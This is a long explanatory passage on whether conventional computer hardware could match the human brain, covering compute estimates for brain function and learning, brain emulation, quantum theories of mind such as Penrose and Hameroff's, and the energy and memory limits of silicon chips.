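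A model also has to calculate when each neuron fires. A very simple rule, applied every hundredth of a second, takes about 100 FLOP/s per neuron. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the flow of charged atoms through the cell's membrane, takes about a million. For 10¹¹ neurons, the total is again between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain at every task, and that there is a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is required. He stresses that he is estimating how much would probably be enough, not the minimum, since a program might do the same tasks more efficiently than the brain.

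A single B200 can exceed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but memory matters too. If each of 10¹⁴ synapses stores one byte, as Moravec assumed, the brain holds 100 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about 500 B200s. A program that copied the brain's structure might therefore need far more chips for memory than for speed.

### What could move the estimate

The estimate based on counting synapses assumes that a computer can ignore a synapse until a spike arrives. If the computer had to update every synapse a thousand times a second, even one FLOP per update would bring the total to between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

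Neurons may also be more complicated than the simple models suggest. In 2020 David Beniaguev and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce the behaviour of a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron, and needed seven layers to do it accurately. Carlsmith calculates that this network uses about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, or 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for a whole brain. He gives this estimate little weight, because a smaller network might do as well and the brain's abilities may not depend on the exact timing of every spike.

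Other evidence points to lower figures. Someone who applied the same counting method to a computer chip they didn't understand might allow one FLOP per transistor per clock tick. For Nvidia's V100, an older graphics chip, this gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, about 200,000 times what the chip can do. The brain may use many unreliable neurons to represent one quantity that a computer could store as a single number. Experiments suggest that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varies in only about ten independent ways.

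In *The Brain vs Deep Learning Part I* (2015), the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers compared neurons with the convolutional networks used in computer vision and estimated a much higher figure for the brain, about 10²¹ FLOP/s. Much of this total comes from dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its signals, because he credits them with a great deal of processing of their own. He concluded that a technological singularity, a runaway acceleration of progress, is unlikely this century.

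Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, criticized this calculation in *Comments on "The Singularity Is Nowhere Near"* (2021). Dettmers had multiplied the number of synapses on a neuron by its number of branches, as if every synapse had a separate effect on every branch. Byrnes replied that a program could add up the effects on each branch and then combine the branches. For a neuron with 10,000 synapses and 250 branches, that takes about 10,250 steps instead of 2.5 million.

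Dettmers also multiplied by 25 to account for combinations of recent moments in time. Byrnes argued that a program only needs to store the neuron's state and update it. He added that most synapses are inactive at any moment, which saves another factor of about ten. Together these changes cut the figure by a factor of about 50,000, to roughly 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, though Byrnes offers this as a criticism and not as his own estimate. In December 2025 he added a note saying he was more confident in the critique than ever.

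Dettmers considered his figure an underestimate because it leaves out the activity of proteins and genes inside neurons. That activity matters for learning, but Carlsmith notes that many of these processes take seconds or minutes, so a program could do a lot of arithmetic for each event without adding much to the total.

Even if Dettmers is right about the brain, 10²¹ FLOP/s is now within reach. Half a million B200s have that peak speed, and the chips would draw about 500 megawatts, which is within the range of the largest data centres. Delays between chips would lower the real speed, but the estimate doesn't put AGI beyond conventional hardware.

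### Simulating more detail, and the energy limit

Matching what a brain can do may take far less computing than brain emulation, which means running a detailed model of the brain's own workings. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then both at Oxford, estimated how much computing emulation would take at several levels of detail, and Carlsmith lists their figures.

| What the emulation tracks | FLOP/s | B200s at peak speed |
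|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 1 |
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10¹⁸ | 500 |
| The chemicals involved in metabolism | 10²⁵ | 5 billion |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ | 5 × 10²⁷ |

Nobody knows what level of detail is enough to simulate a brain, and the choice affects estimates of the computing required far more than any dispute about the number of synapses. In an informal poll at a workshop on the subject, most participants expected the necessary level to lie between modelling neurons' spikes and modelling their metabolism.

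The brain's energy use gives a rough ceiling on how much computation its tasks require. Landauer's limit allows at most 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures a second at the brain's power. An ordinary 8-bit FLOP erases at least eight bits, so a conventional computer running on the same power could do no more than about 10²¹ FLOPs a second.

This bound isn't strict, because reversible computing avoids the limit, but Carlsmith thinks the brain is unlikely to rely on it. A typical spike in the cortex releases more than ten billion times Landauer's minimum energy for one bit, so neurons appear to be far less efficient than the limit allows. Estimates for simulating a brain's molecules are much higher than this ceiling, but the two are compatible because most of what the molecules do is probably irrelevant to the brain's abilities.

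### A lifetime of learning

The same estimates suggest how much computing a brain needs to learn. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain performs 10²⁴ FLOP in 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years. Carlsmith's full range of speeds gives between 10²² and 10²⁶ FLOP.

AI companies have already passed these totals. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times the central figure for a human lifetime. This is one of the largest training runs with a public estimate. Some runs in 2026 are probably larger, but companies rarely publish the totals for their newest models. For comparison, 100,000 B200s running at 40% of their peak speed for 100 days would perform about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

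Matching the amount of computation a brain or evolution used would not be enough to produce general intelligence, because the total doesn't specify which operations to perform. A weather forecast could use 10²⁴ FLOP without producing intelligence. Evolution gave the newborn brain a method of learning and a lot of useful structure, and nobody knows how to write them down.

Current methods also learn less from each example than people do. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind, played about five million games against itself during training. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play fewer than 200,000. This difference helps explain how a model can use far more computing than a human brain does in a lifetime and still lack a typical person's breadth. Genewein and colleagues judge that today's models do lack that breadth.

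### Repeating evolution

Evolution produced human intelligence, including its methods of learning, through undirected trial and error. Engineers could in principle repeat this by simulating evolution, so the computing needed for that simulation would be an upper limit on the computing needed to develop AGI.

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, estimated this total in 2020 at about 10⁴¹ FLOP. She assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time since the first nervous systems evolved, and that their brains performed about 10⁴ FLOP/s on average, comparable to a tiny worm's. Together they would perform 10²⁵ FLOP/s, or 10⁴¹ FLOP over roughly 10¹⁶ seconds (several hundred million years).

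This is about 200 trillion times the estimate for Grok 4. At the B200's efficiency, the computation would take as much energy as humanity uses in about 80 million years. Simulating evolution is therefore not a practical way to build AGI on present chips.

The estimate could be too low or too high. It covers only nervous systems, and a simulation would also need bodies and an environment in which intelligence is an advantage. But engineers could use much less computing by selecting directly for intelligence, whereas evolution also had to select for things like resistance to disease.

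Evolution did much better than the blind searches of Solomonoff's and Levin's theories. The human genome has about three billion letters, or six billion bits. Trying every genome of that length would take 2⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ attempts, a number with nearly two billion digits. Evolution avoided this by keeping small improvements and building on them.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised a deeper problem in a 2012 paper, *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* People can only observe a history in which evolution produced intelligence. Even if intelligent life appears on just one suitable planet in 10³⁰, anyone who asks how likely it is to evolve will live on a planet where it did. Our existence therefore does not show that rerunning evolution would probably produce intelligence again, and engineers might have to repeat the 10⁴¹ FLOP computation a vast number of times.

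How serious this is depends partly on how people should reason from their own existence, which philosophers dispute. On one view, people should favour theories on which more observers exist, which supports the idea that intelligence evolves easily. On another, our existence alone tells us very little about how easily intelligence evolves.

Octopuses and crows provide evidence that avoids this difficulty. Both are good at solving problems, yet their last common ancestor lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had a very simple nervous system. Humans could have existed without either of them, so their abilities suggest that evolution can get from simple nervous systems to fairly clever animals without extraordinary luck. But the origin of nervous systems and the step from a crow's intelligence to a person's may each still have been very unlikely.

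The selection effect applies only to the cost of finding intelligence, not to estimates of the computing needed to run it.

### Copying a brain

Someone who could copy a working brain in enough detail would not need to search for a program. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews two decades of work towards this and estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide are pursuing it directly. An emulation requires recordings of the brain's activity, a map of its wiring and a digital model that combines them, according to one author's announcement, *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 Launched*.

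*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) concludes that the main shortage is of experimental data, not hardware or algorithms. It reports that nobody has recorded an organism's full brain at the level of single neurons.

A wiring map alone is not enough to simulate a brain. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Carlsmith found that, as of 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one in a wide range of situations. The map shows which neurons connect, but not exactly how strongly they affect one another or how each one responds.

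Researchers have had more success with parts of a fruit fly's behaviour. In 2024 Philip Shiu, who also co-wrote the 2025 review, and his colleagues simulated more than 125,000 neurons of an adult fly's brain using a map of its wiring. Every neuron followed the same simple rule, adding up its inputs and firing when they passed a threshold. When the team activated the simulated neurons that sense sugar, the model predicted which other neurons would respond and which ones make the fly extend its mouthparts to feed. About nine in ten of the predictions they could check matched experiments on real flies.

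Those checks mostly concerned feeding and grooming. The model did not learn, and it left out many chemical signals and the brain activity that occurs without a stimulus. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a version of it to a simulated body that walked, groomed itself and fed. The model covers the brain but not the nerve cord that coordinates a fly's legs, so separate software had to turn the model's signals into steps. The model is good evidence that wiring can predict some simple responses, but it doesn't show that anyone has reproduced all of a fly's abilities.

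Zanichelli and colleagues think that faithful emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could be possible within the decade, for the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Larger brains are much harder to emulate. Compared with a fruit fly, a mouse has about 500 times as many neurons and a human about a million times as many. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate that imaging a mouse's brain would cost $200 million to $300 million, and that having people check the resulting map would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion.

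The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation "likely a few decades away". The wait is mostly because brains are hard to measure. This bottleneck is not a hard limit, and it would delay AGI only if developers had to copy a brain to build it.

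## Quantum effects in the brain (from 1989)

Estimates of the brain's computing power that count spikes and synapses assume that the brain doesn't compute with quantum states. Some researchers think it does, in broadly the same way as engineered quantum computers. A digital computer could simulate such a brain, though it might need an impractical amount of time. In 1989, Penrose made the much stronger claim that no computer can simulate the brain, however much time and memory it has. This claim requires undiscovered physics, and if it is true, the physical Church-Turing thesis is false.

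### What it takes to simulate a quantum computer

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a superposition, a combination of both values with a number attached to each. Qubits can also be entangled, which means describing each one separately does not fully describe their joint state. A full description then needs one number for every combination of 0s and 1s, or 2ⁿ numbers for n qubits.

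Storing the state of 50 qubits at the usual 16 bytes per number takes about 18 petabytes (18 million gigabytes). Each further qubit doubles the total, so 266 qubits would require more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. De Raedt, Kraus and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Quantum Computer Simulation of 50 Qubits on Europe's First Exascale Supercomputer*, reported the first simulation of a general-purpose quantum computer with 50 qubits. They used 16,384 of the supercomputer's processors and still had to compress each number into two bytes, which generally loses some precision.

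A digital computer can avoid storing all these numbers. The lecture notes *Quantum Computing* (2019) describe how it can follow one possible sequence of intermediate states at a time, reusing the same memory for each, and add up their contributions. This takes a modest amount of memory but an enormous amount of time.

The best general method known takes exponential time, according to *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026). Nobody has proved that exponential time is necessary. A proof would settle another famous open question, whether some problems can be solved with a limited amount of memory but not in a similarly limited amount of time.

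Quantum computing in the brain would therefore be a serious obstacle to AGI on conventional hardware only if it involved many entangled qubits and classical computers had no shortcut for simulating it. De Raedt and colleagues note that specialised programs have simulated up to 100 qubits when the calculation is short or the entanglement limited. Human abilities also show little sign of quantum computing. People are very bad at factoring large numbers and simulating molecules, the best-known tasks at which quantum computers should have a huge advantage.

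### Penrose and Hameroff's theory

Standard quantum mechanics has two rules for how a system's state changes. Between measurements, the state changes smoothly, following Schrödinger's equation, which a computer can solve. When someone measures the system, its state jumps at random to one of the possible outcomes. Physicists call this jump collapse, and they disagree about what it is.

Penrose thinks collapse is a physical process caused by gravity. Mass curves space and time, so an object in two places at once would produce two slightly different curvatures. He argues that this situation is unstable and lasts for an average time of

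τ ≈ ħ/E_G

where E_G is roughly the energy needed to pull the object's two copies apart against their gravitational attraction. Hameroff and Penrose (2014), in *Consciousness in the universe*, give two examples. A single isolated electron might stay in superposition for thousands of years, but a ten-kilogram cat would collapse in less than 10⁻⁴³ seconds.

Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthetist at the University of Arizona, suggested that this might happen in the brain's microtubules, which are hollow tubes, 25 nanometres wide, that form part of the scaffolding inside cells. They are made of a protein called tubulin, and each neuron contains about a billion tubulins. In the theory, tubulins act as qubits and compute together until enough mass is in superposition for gravity to collapse the superposition. The resulting state influences whether neurons fire.

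Hameroff and Penrose calculated that a superposition of 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins would collapse after 25 milliseconds if it separated each carbon nucleus from itself by about the width of the nucleus. That interval matches a brain rhythm of 40 cycles a second. If one tubulin in a thousand takes part, the superposition would involve 20,000 neurons. They identify each collapse with a moment of consciousness, which Penrose believes is necessary for genuine understanding and therefore relevant to intelligence.

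The tubulins follow Schrödinger's equation until the collapse, which is the only non-computable step. In standard theory the outcome of the collapse is random, but Hameroff and Penrose propose that some unknown, non-computable law helps to select it. The tubulins have to stay isolated until then, because any entanglement with their surroundings would add randomness that hides the law's effect.

The theory doesn't specify this law. Its formula gives only the average time before a collapse, and the exact moment is random in the theory's current form. A computer with a source of random numbers could simulate that. The reason to expect anything uncomputable is Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem, so the physics adds no independent support.

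In *Turing Machines Cannot Simulate the Human Mind*, Muraleedharan (2022) claims that a series of collapses can compute sequences that no Turing machine can. If the outcomes are random, such a sequence is no more useful than an endless record of radioactive decays.

### How long a quantum state could last in the brain

Quantum computing requires a superposition to last until the calculation is finished. When a stray molecule bounces off an object in a superposition of positions, the molecule's later path depends on the object's position and so records it. The superposition then becomes, for practical purposes, ordinary uncertainty about where the object is. This process, called decoherence, is the main difficulty in building quantum computers.

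Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how quickly decoherence destroys quantum superpositions in the brain. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane. A neuron in a superposition of firing and resting would therefore have about a million ions on both sides of the membrane at once, and a single collision with any of them would end the superposition by revealing which side they were on. Each ion collides with something about every 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, so with a million ions the superposition would last about 10⁻²⁰ seconds.

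Tegmark considered a pulse of electric charge in two places at once along a microtubule. The pull of the nearest ion alone would destroy this superposition in about 10⁻¹³ seconds. The brain processes involved in thought take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, at least ten billion times longer.

In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?* (2002), Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński accepted the result for neurons but objected that the microtubule calculation describes a different theory. They made three changes:

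- The two positions are about the width of an atomic nucleus apart, not the width of a microtubule. This is some ten million times closer, so the surroundings have more difficulty telling them apart.
- Each tubulin interacts with nearby ions through its dipole (the separation of its positive and negative charge), which has a weaker effect than a net charge.
- The surrounding water and protein weaken electric forces by a factor of ten.

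They also suggested that a gel of the protein actin forms around bundles of microtubules and keeps ions further away.

| Estimate | What is in superposition | How long it lasts (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | a neuron firing and resting | 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Tegmark | a pulse of charge in a microtubule | 10⁻¹³ |
| Hagan and colleagues | tubulin | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| Hagan and colleagues | tubulin surrounded by gel | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |

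The longest of these times would be long enough for the theory, but the calculation uses the dipole of only one tubulin. The theory requires 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins in a single joint superposition, and a disturbance to any one of them would destroy the whole superposition. If the disturbances are independent, the joint state would last at most 1/100,000 as long as one tubulin's, which is under a microsecond even inside the gel.

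Hagan and colleagues also point out that, in Tegmark's formula, superpositions become shorter-lived as the temperature falls, the opposite of what experiments find. This is a fair criticism, but they acknowledge that their own revised formula has the same flaw. Another calculation, in *Quantum Models of Mind*, gave lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ seconds for interactions with single ions and 10⁻¹⁶ seconds for interactions with dipoles. None of these estimates is precise, but most are far shorter than the theory originally needed.

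Hameroff and Penrose have since suggested that a superposition may need to last only 10⁻⁸ seconds. They propose that the brain's rhythms come from very fast vibrations at slightly different frequencies, which drift in and out of step at a slower rate. But a faster collapse requires more mass, so about a billion neurons, roughly 1% of the brain's total, would have to take part. The required time is still 100,000 times longer than Tegmark's estimate of how long a superposition lasts in microtubules.

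### Fisher's nuclear spins

In *Quantum Cognition*, the physicist Matthew Fisher (2015) looked for something in the brain that decoherence would affect much less. He chose the nucleus of the phosphorus atom, which has a property called spin that can serve as a qubit. Electric fields barely affect this spin, so it is much better protected from decoherence than the position of an ion.

The proposal starts with ATP, a molecule that cells break down for energy, which can release a pair of linked phosphates. According to *Quantum effects in the brain* (2019), Fisher expects the enzyme that splits this pair to leave the two phosphorus spins entangled. The phosphates then combine with calcium into clusters called Posner molecules, which shield the spins and can enter different neurons. *Spin quantum computing, spin quantum cognition* (2025) explains that the spins affect how a Posner molecule rotates,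 and therefore how likely it is to bind to another. Pairs that bind can break up and release calcium, which makes a neuron more likely to signal to its neighbours. In this way, entangled spins could link the firing of separate neurons.

Every step of Fisher's proposal uses standard quantum mechanics, so a digital computer could simulate it, and the proposal does not support Penrose's claim. The process might not do much computing either. *Quantum information in the Posner model of quantum cognition* (2017) works out which operations Posner molecules could perform in principle, but sometimes assumes complete control over individual atoms and molecules, which a cell is unlikely to have. *Can biological quantum networks solve NP-hard problems?* (2019) concludes that the spins might change the rates of some reactions in an otherwise classical brain, but would hardly provide anything like quantum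 computing. A classical simulation could include such an effect by adjusting the rates.

### Light in microtubules

Recent experiments have found some evidence of quantum effects in microtubules. Tubulin contains tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light and re-emits some of it. When many tryptophan molecules are close together, they can act as a group and emit light faster than they would separately, a quantum effect called superradiance. Babcock, Montes-Cabrera and colleagues predicted this for microtubules in *Ultraviolet superradiance from mega-networks of tryptophan in biological architectures* (2023) and tested it by measuring the fraction of absorbed light that was re-emitted. The fraction was 12.4% for tryptophan alone, 10.6% for tubulin and 17.6% for microtubules.

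The rise from tubulin to microtubules fits the prediction and is good evidence that tryptophan molecules can act together at room temperature. But the samples were in a salt solution, not in living neurons, and the experiment did not store or process any information.

Other researchers measured how far absorbed energy travels through a microtubule. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* reports that the average distance was 6.6 nanometres, falling to 5.6 with the anaesthetic etomidate and 5.8 with isoflurane. Supporters of the theory see this as a sign that anaesthetics work by damping quantum effects. However, a tubulin is about 8 nanometres long, so even without an anaesthetic the energy typically travels less than the length of one tubulin, which is far from a joint state across thousands of neurons.

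It is also unclear whether the energy moves in a distinctively quantum way or hops at random from one molecule to the next. The review *Quantum in Biology, Quantum for Biology, and Biology for Quantum* (May 2026) considers this unresolved. It says that claims of quantum computing in microtubules on the scale needed for cognition are speculative and controversial.

### Anaesthesia in rats

If anaesthetics cause unconsciousness by acting on microtubules, a drug that stabilises microtubules might delay unconsciousness. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this on eight rats in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*. They gave the rats the anaesthetic isoflurane and timed how long each took to lose the ability to turn over when placed on its back. The rats took an average of 69 seconds longer after an injection of epothilone B (p = 0.0016).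 The people timing the rats did not know when they had received epothilone B.

The main weakness is that every session without the drug came before the sessions with it, and rats can build up tolerance to isoflurane. Four rats that did not receive the drug also took 69 seconds longer by the end of their sessions. Khan and colleagues estimated that tolerance could explain about 40 seconds of the increase in the main experiment. But when they left out eight outlying measurements, their 95% confidence interval for the whole effect was only 13 to 43 seconds, so tolerance might account for most or all of it.

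A later study broadly replicated the result with other drugs that act on microtubules, according to *Quantum theories of consciousness*, a critical review from April 2026. The effect may well be real, but microtubules also carry supplies around a neuron, so a drug that acts on them could change the response to an anaesthetic without any quantum effect. The rat experiment did not measure any quantum effects, and it does not bear on what the brain can compute.

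### Tests of gravitational collapse

Physicists can test the collapse part of the theory without using brains. In a version by the Hungarian physicist Lajos Diósi, collapse jostles charged particles and makes them give off faint radiation. In 2020 a team that included Diósi reported searching for this radiation with a germanium detector deep under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. The team found too little radiation for the simplest version to be correct. Diósi's version can still be correct only if its equations spread the mass of each nucleus over at least 0.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about ten times more than the team expected.

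This is a serious problem for the microtubule theory if it relies on Diósi's version. Hameroff and Penrose assumed that the mass of each carbon nucleus is concentrated within 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres. Spreading that mass out as widely as the experiment requires reduces E_G by a factor of roughly 10¹³. A collapse within 25 milliseconds would then require more than 10²³ tubulins, but a brain has only about 10²⁰. In 2022 several members of the team published their own analysis and concluded that the simplest form of the theory is highly implausible.

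The search does not rule out a kind of collapse that gives off no radiation. But even detecting gravitational collapse would not show that brains can do something computers cannot. The outcomes of the collapse would also have to follow an uncomputable law, and no experiment could establish this directly, because for any finite list of results there is a program that prints it.

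## Limits of the silicon chip (from 2005)

If the brain doesn't depend on quantum computing or undiscovered physics, whether conventional hardware can match it depends largely on how good silicon chips can get. The laws of physics allow computers far better than today's, but silicon transistors have tighter limits. Chip makers reached one around 2005, when shrinking transistors stopped making them much faster. Tim Dettmers, who made the high estimate of the brain's computing power described earlier, argues that limits like this put AGI out of reach.

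### Why smaller transistors stopped being faster

For decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a trend called Moore's law after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore. The law covers only the number of transistors. A separate rule, Dennard scaling, explains why smaller transistors also made computers faster. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked it out in 1974.

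Switching a transistor charges or discharges a tiny capacitor, which takes energy proportional to CV², where C is the capacitance and V the voltage. If engineers reduce every dimension and the voltage by a factor of 1.4, the capacitance falls by the same factor, so each switch takes about 2.7 times less energy. The transistor also switches 1.4 times as fast, so it uses about half as much power. Twice as many transistors then fit in the same area, and the chip gives off no more heat than before.

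This worked only while the voltage kept falling. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off. Running it at a lower voltage means lowering the threshold voltage at which it turns on, and at room temperature each 60-millivolt cut in the threshold can raise the leakage up to tenfold. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites estimates that leakage power grew from 0.01% of switching power in chips with 1-micrometre features to about 10% in chips with 0.1-micrometre features.

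By about 2005, engineers could no longer lower the voltage at the old rate as they shrank transistors. If the voltage stays the same, running the smaller transistors 1.4 times as fast doubles the heat from each square millimetre. Manufacturers therefore held clock speeds at a few billion cycles a second and used the extra transistors to do more operations at once. This suited neural networks, which mostly need huge numbers of multiplications and additions that don't depend on one another.

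Leakage turned out to be a partial bottleneck. Forecasters in the early 2000s expected it to dominate chips' power use by the end of the decade. Instead, manufacturers adopted the FinFET, a transistor that leaks far less because its gate wraps around a thin fin of silicon.

Transistors are also shrinking more slowly. In *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, the Stanford computer architect John Hennessy (2026) writes that the time between chip generations is growing, and that the industry abandoned its long-running roadmap about ten years ago because it had become too hard to follow. Names like "3 nanometre" no longer describe a real dimension. Neighbouring gates on such a chip are about 48 nanometres apart, and Ho and colleagues cite a newer roadmap in which that distance falls to 38 nanometres by 2037. Energy efficiency doubled every 1.5 years until 2000, but has since taken about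 2.7 years to double.

### How much efficiency silicon has left

Ho and colleagues estimated how far energy efficiency can improve before the present kind of chip reaches its limit. They added up the energy needed to switch transistors and to charge the wires between them. They considered 4-bit arithmetic, the least precise kind that looks useful for neural networks, and gave a range of values for each quantity.

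| Quantity, for an ideal chip | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 10⁻¹⁸ J |
| Transistors switched per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Wire charged per switch | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| Capacitance per metre of wire | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ F | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F |
| Voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

The lowest switching energy is about ten times Landauer's minimum for erasing a bit, because a transistor much closer to the minimum would flip at random too often. The figure of 30 switches comes from a 4-bit multiplier with only about 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch at any one time. Real chips also need control circuits, so the range goes up to 3,000 switches. In theory a transistor could work at 0.036 volts, but its "on" current would then be only about four times its "off" current, and correcting the resulting errors would probably cancel the energy saving.

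The energy for the transistors is the energy per switch times the number of switches. For the wires, it is capacitance per metre × length × number of wires × V². With the logarithmic midpoint of each range, the transistors and wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, which together would allow about 10¹⁶ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues instead repeatedly drew random values from the ranges and got a typical result of 4.7 × 10¹⁵. Their result is lower because a high value for either the transistors or the wires is enough to make the total energy high.

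A 16-bit multiplication needs roughly 16 times as much circuitry as a 4-bit one, so the limit for 16-bit numbers is about 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip at the time of the estimate, performs about 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule, which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement. The estimate has a standard deviation of about a factor of five either way, so 40-fold and 1,000-fold improvements are both plausible.

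The best AI chips have been getting 40% more energy-efficient each year (Rahman, 2024, *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*). At that pace, a 207-fold gain would take about 16 years, so chips would reach the limit in the late 2030s.

On the brain's 20 watts, a chip at this limit could do about 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, six times what Carlsmith thought would probably be enough to match the brain's abilities. Even reaching Dettmers's estimate of 10²¹ FLOP/s would take only about 3.4 megawatts, compared with 500 megawatts on B200s. AGI does not have to be that efficient, because electricity costs much less than the chips. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023, and Ho and colleagues put the electricity to run it for five years at about $3,000.

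### The memory wall

The estimate mainly covers the short wires inside a chip's arithmetic circuits, but moving data over longer distances takes much more energy. In current chips, a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), whereas reading one bit from external memory takes about 5 picojoules. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes about 500 times as much energy as operating on it once. A chip can approach the limit only if it uses each number many times after fetching it.

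Moving data also takes time. The H100 can do 989 × 10¹² 16-bit operations a second, but can read only 3.35 × 10¹² bytes a second from its main memory. To run at full speed, it has to do about 295 operations for every byte it reads. Arithmetic has sped up faster than memory for decades, and engineers call the resulting obstacle the memory wall.

Generating text for a single user takes far fewer than 295 operations per byte. A language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training. It uses each weight for one multiplication and one addition, which works out to one operation per byte if the weights are 16-bit numbers, two if they are 8-bit and four if they are 4-bit.

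For example, a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights just fits in an H100's memory. Reading the weights takes 21 milliseconds per token, while the arithmetic takes about 0.14 milliseconds, so the arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99% of the time and the user gets at most 48 tokens a second.

Companies reduce this waste by serving many users together, because the chip can read a weight once and use it for all of them. With 16-bit weights, about 295 simultaneous users would keep an H100 busy. But the chip also stores intermediate results for each conversation, which other conversations can't share, so the waste returns when conversations are long. Training has much less of this waste, because the text already exists and the chip can process thousands of tokens at once.

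Nvidia's 2026 chip, Rubin, has much faster memory but hasn't removed the wall. The Rubin figures come from Nvidia.

| | H100 (2022) | Rubin (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 989 × 10¹² | 4,000 × 10¹² |
| 8-bit operations per second | 1,979 × 10¹² | 17,500 × 10¹² |
| Bytes read per second | 3.35 × 10¹² | 19.2 × 10¹² |
| Operations per byte to stay busy, 16-bit | 295 | 208 |
| Operations per byte to stay busy, 8-bit | 591 | 911 |

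In January 2026, Nvidia was promising a memory bandwidth of 22 × 10¹² bytes a second for Rubin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*. That is somewhat more than Nvidia now lists, but even at the lower figure, Rubin could generate text for a single user almost six times as fast as an H100, if the model fits in the memory of both.

The memory wall makes AI more expensive, but it doesn't seem to rule out a program as large as a brain. About 350 Rubin chips could hold the 100 terabytes that a brain's synapses might store. They could read all of it 67 times a second, while Carlsmith estimates that the average neuron fires at most once a second. If the program had to update every synapse every millisecond, it would need about 5,000 chips, and Nvidia expects a 100-megawatt data centre to hold 40,000.

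### The dispute between Dettmers and Fu

In December 2025 Dettmers published the essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who also works for the company Together AI, replied the same month with *Yes, AGI Can Happen*.

Dettmers starts from the difficulty of moving data. As transistors shrink, arithmetic takes fewer resources, but memory takes relatively more. A processor's caches, the small memories close to its arithmetic circuits, all use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because they are further away. He says engineers could easily build a chip that does 10¹⁹ operations a second, but it would be useless because no memory could supply it with data fast enough. He also thinks the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is close to the best physically possible way of combining local arithmetic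 with distant information. If he is right, better chips and better network designs can add little.

Fu answers that developers waste most of the hardware they have. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), which summarises his essay, says that leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' peak speed, and that running finished models often uses less than 10%. For one of its largest models, Meta reported 390 × 10¹² operations a second per chip, which Nesov, a commentator on AI, calculates is about 20% of the peak for 8-bit numbers.

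Raising chip utilization from 20% to 60% would triple the computing that developers get from the same chips in training. But this is a one-off gain of at most fivefold, and utilization is low when running models partly because of the memory wall. Software can recover some of the loss, for example by processing several users' requests together, but it can't make the memory faster.

Hardware designers are making progress on that problem. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The first measure accounts for memory and communication between chips, so the difference suggests that newer hardware is better suited to running agents, as well as more plentiful.

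Dettmers also claims that graphics chips reached their best performance for the money around 2018. He says later gains came from features that designers can add only once, such as special circuits for multiplying matrices, faster memory, and 8-bit and then 4-bit numbers. He concludes that the last generation with significant improvements has already arrived.

The price record contradicts the 2018 date. Epoch AI found that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, after inflation. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times what the P100 did in 2016 but has about 200 times the performance, or about 37 times the performance per dollar. Some of that gain came before 2018, but the GB300 also offers about 3.6 times the performance per dollar of the A100, which came out in 2020. The measure multiplies operations by the number of bits in each, so doubling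 a chip's speed by halving its precision doesn't count as a gain. However, it uses peak speeds, which real programs rarely reach.

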